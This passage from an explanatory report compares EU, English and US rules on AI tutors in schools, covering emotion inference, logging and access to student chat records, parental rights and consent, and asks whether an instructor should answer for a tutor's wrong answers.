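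Some rules already apply to ordinary AI tutors. The ban on inferring students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. The Commission's earlier guidance limits the ban to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so the tone labels that Mindjoy derives from typed messages appear to be allowed. Schools must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, a weaker duty than the original one, which was to ensure it. EU data protection law covers any chat that the school can link to a student. The school must have a legal basis for keeping the chat, tell students who may read it, and keep no more data than it needs.

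### England: plenty about the student, little about the tutor

The English standards are expectations for suppliers and do not have the force of law, though many overlap with data protection and online safety law. They were still government policy in June 2026, when the education minister Olivia Bailey told Parliament in a written answer, *Schools* (2026), that they set clear expectations. Unlike the EU's high-risk rules, they clearly cover ordinary tutors, because their listed uses include "personal tutors and chatbots".

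Under the standards, the product should record prompts and responses. Teachers should receive reports on how long each learner uses it, how often learners ask it to do their thinking for them, and how personal their conversations become, without seeing the content of the personal messages. Suppliers should store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, use it only for those purposes, and let only authorised staff see it. Under the Information Commissioner's code for children's services, suppliers should tell children clearly when someone is monitoring them.

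The monitoring section calls for alerts about harmful content and possible safeguarding issues, but not about wrong answers. A tutor that keeps wrongly telling students to multiply by 1.96 could therefore meet these expectations. Suppliers must test their products and make sure they work consistently as intended, but *Generative AI* doesn't specify how accurate a tutor must be.

### The United States: who may open the record

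The main federal law on student records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, covers schools and universities that receive federal education funds. A chat that identifies a student is probably an education record if the school or a vendor acting for it keeps the chat. The school may then show it without consent to staff with a "legitimate educational interest". An instructor checking the AI tutor in her own course should normally qualify, but a colleague who is only curious would not. A vendor may hold the chats on similar terms if the school keeps direct control over how the vendor uses them.

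FERPA also gives parents the right to inspect their child's records. This right passes to the student when they turn 18 or start college. A 15-year-old who tells a school's AI tutor about a problem at home may therefore create a record her parents can ask to read, which few teenagers will expect. In a health or safety emergency, the school can also share information, without consent, with people who need it to protect someone.

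The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires commercial online services to get a parent's consent to collect data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission has long let schools consent for parents if the service uses the data only for education, but its 2025 amendments did not write this arrangement into the rule. The amendments forbid services from keeping children's data indefinitely. A school that wants to compare the tutor's errors from year to year should therefore save them without the children's details.

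Neither law requires anyone to check whether a tutor's answers are correct. In July 2025 the US Department of Education told schools that they could spend federal grants on AI tutoring. It asked that educators lead the use of AI tutoring and that the tutoring comply with privacy law. States add their own rules. California, for example, bars school technology companies from selling pupils' information, and Ohio required its public school districts to adopt an AI policy by July 2026.

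### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

The legal duties fall mostly on the vendor and the school. The instructor's duties come largely from her job and what the school assigns her.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | English standards | US privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Design the system so that a person can oversee it | Log chats, send alerts, report to teachers | Get consent for under-13s, use records only as the school allows |
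| School | Appoint trained overseers with authority and support | Name a safeguarding lead | Control who may open records |
| Instructor | Do the oversight the school assigns | Act on the reports | Open only what her work requires |

There is a good case for holding the instructor responsible for what the tutor teaches. She knows the course, and nobody else would notice when an otherwise correct answer uses the wrong version of the t test for it. Students already expect her to take responsibility for the textbook and the human assistants. If the vendor, the IT department and the teaching staff share responsibility, each may assume that another is checking and leave Lena's handout in place for another year.

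The case against holding the instructor responsible for the tutor's errors is that she often lacks the means to catch them. She may not have chosen the tutor, the vendor can change the model overnight, and some dashboards don't show the answers she is supposed to check. In the hypothetical course with 300 students, two hours of review a week caught fewer than half of the errors. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. An instructor who is named on the course page but can't open the log fits this description.

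It seems fair to hold an instructor responsible for what she controls, such as the handouts, the prompt and any error that someone has reported to her. She can answer for other errors only if the school gives her access to the chats and time to read them. The AI Act ties the duty to oversee a system to support for the person doing it, but only for high-risk systems. An instructor whose AI tutor isn't high-risk may get the same job without any legal claim to training or time. Her school can fix this by counting the review as part of her workload. If it won't pay for those hours, it should at least tell students that nobody regularly checks the tutor's answers.
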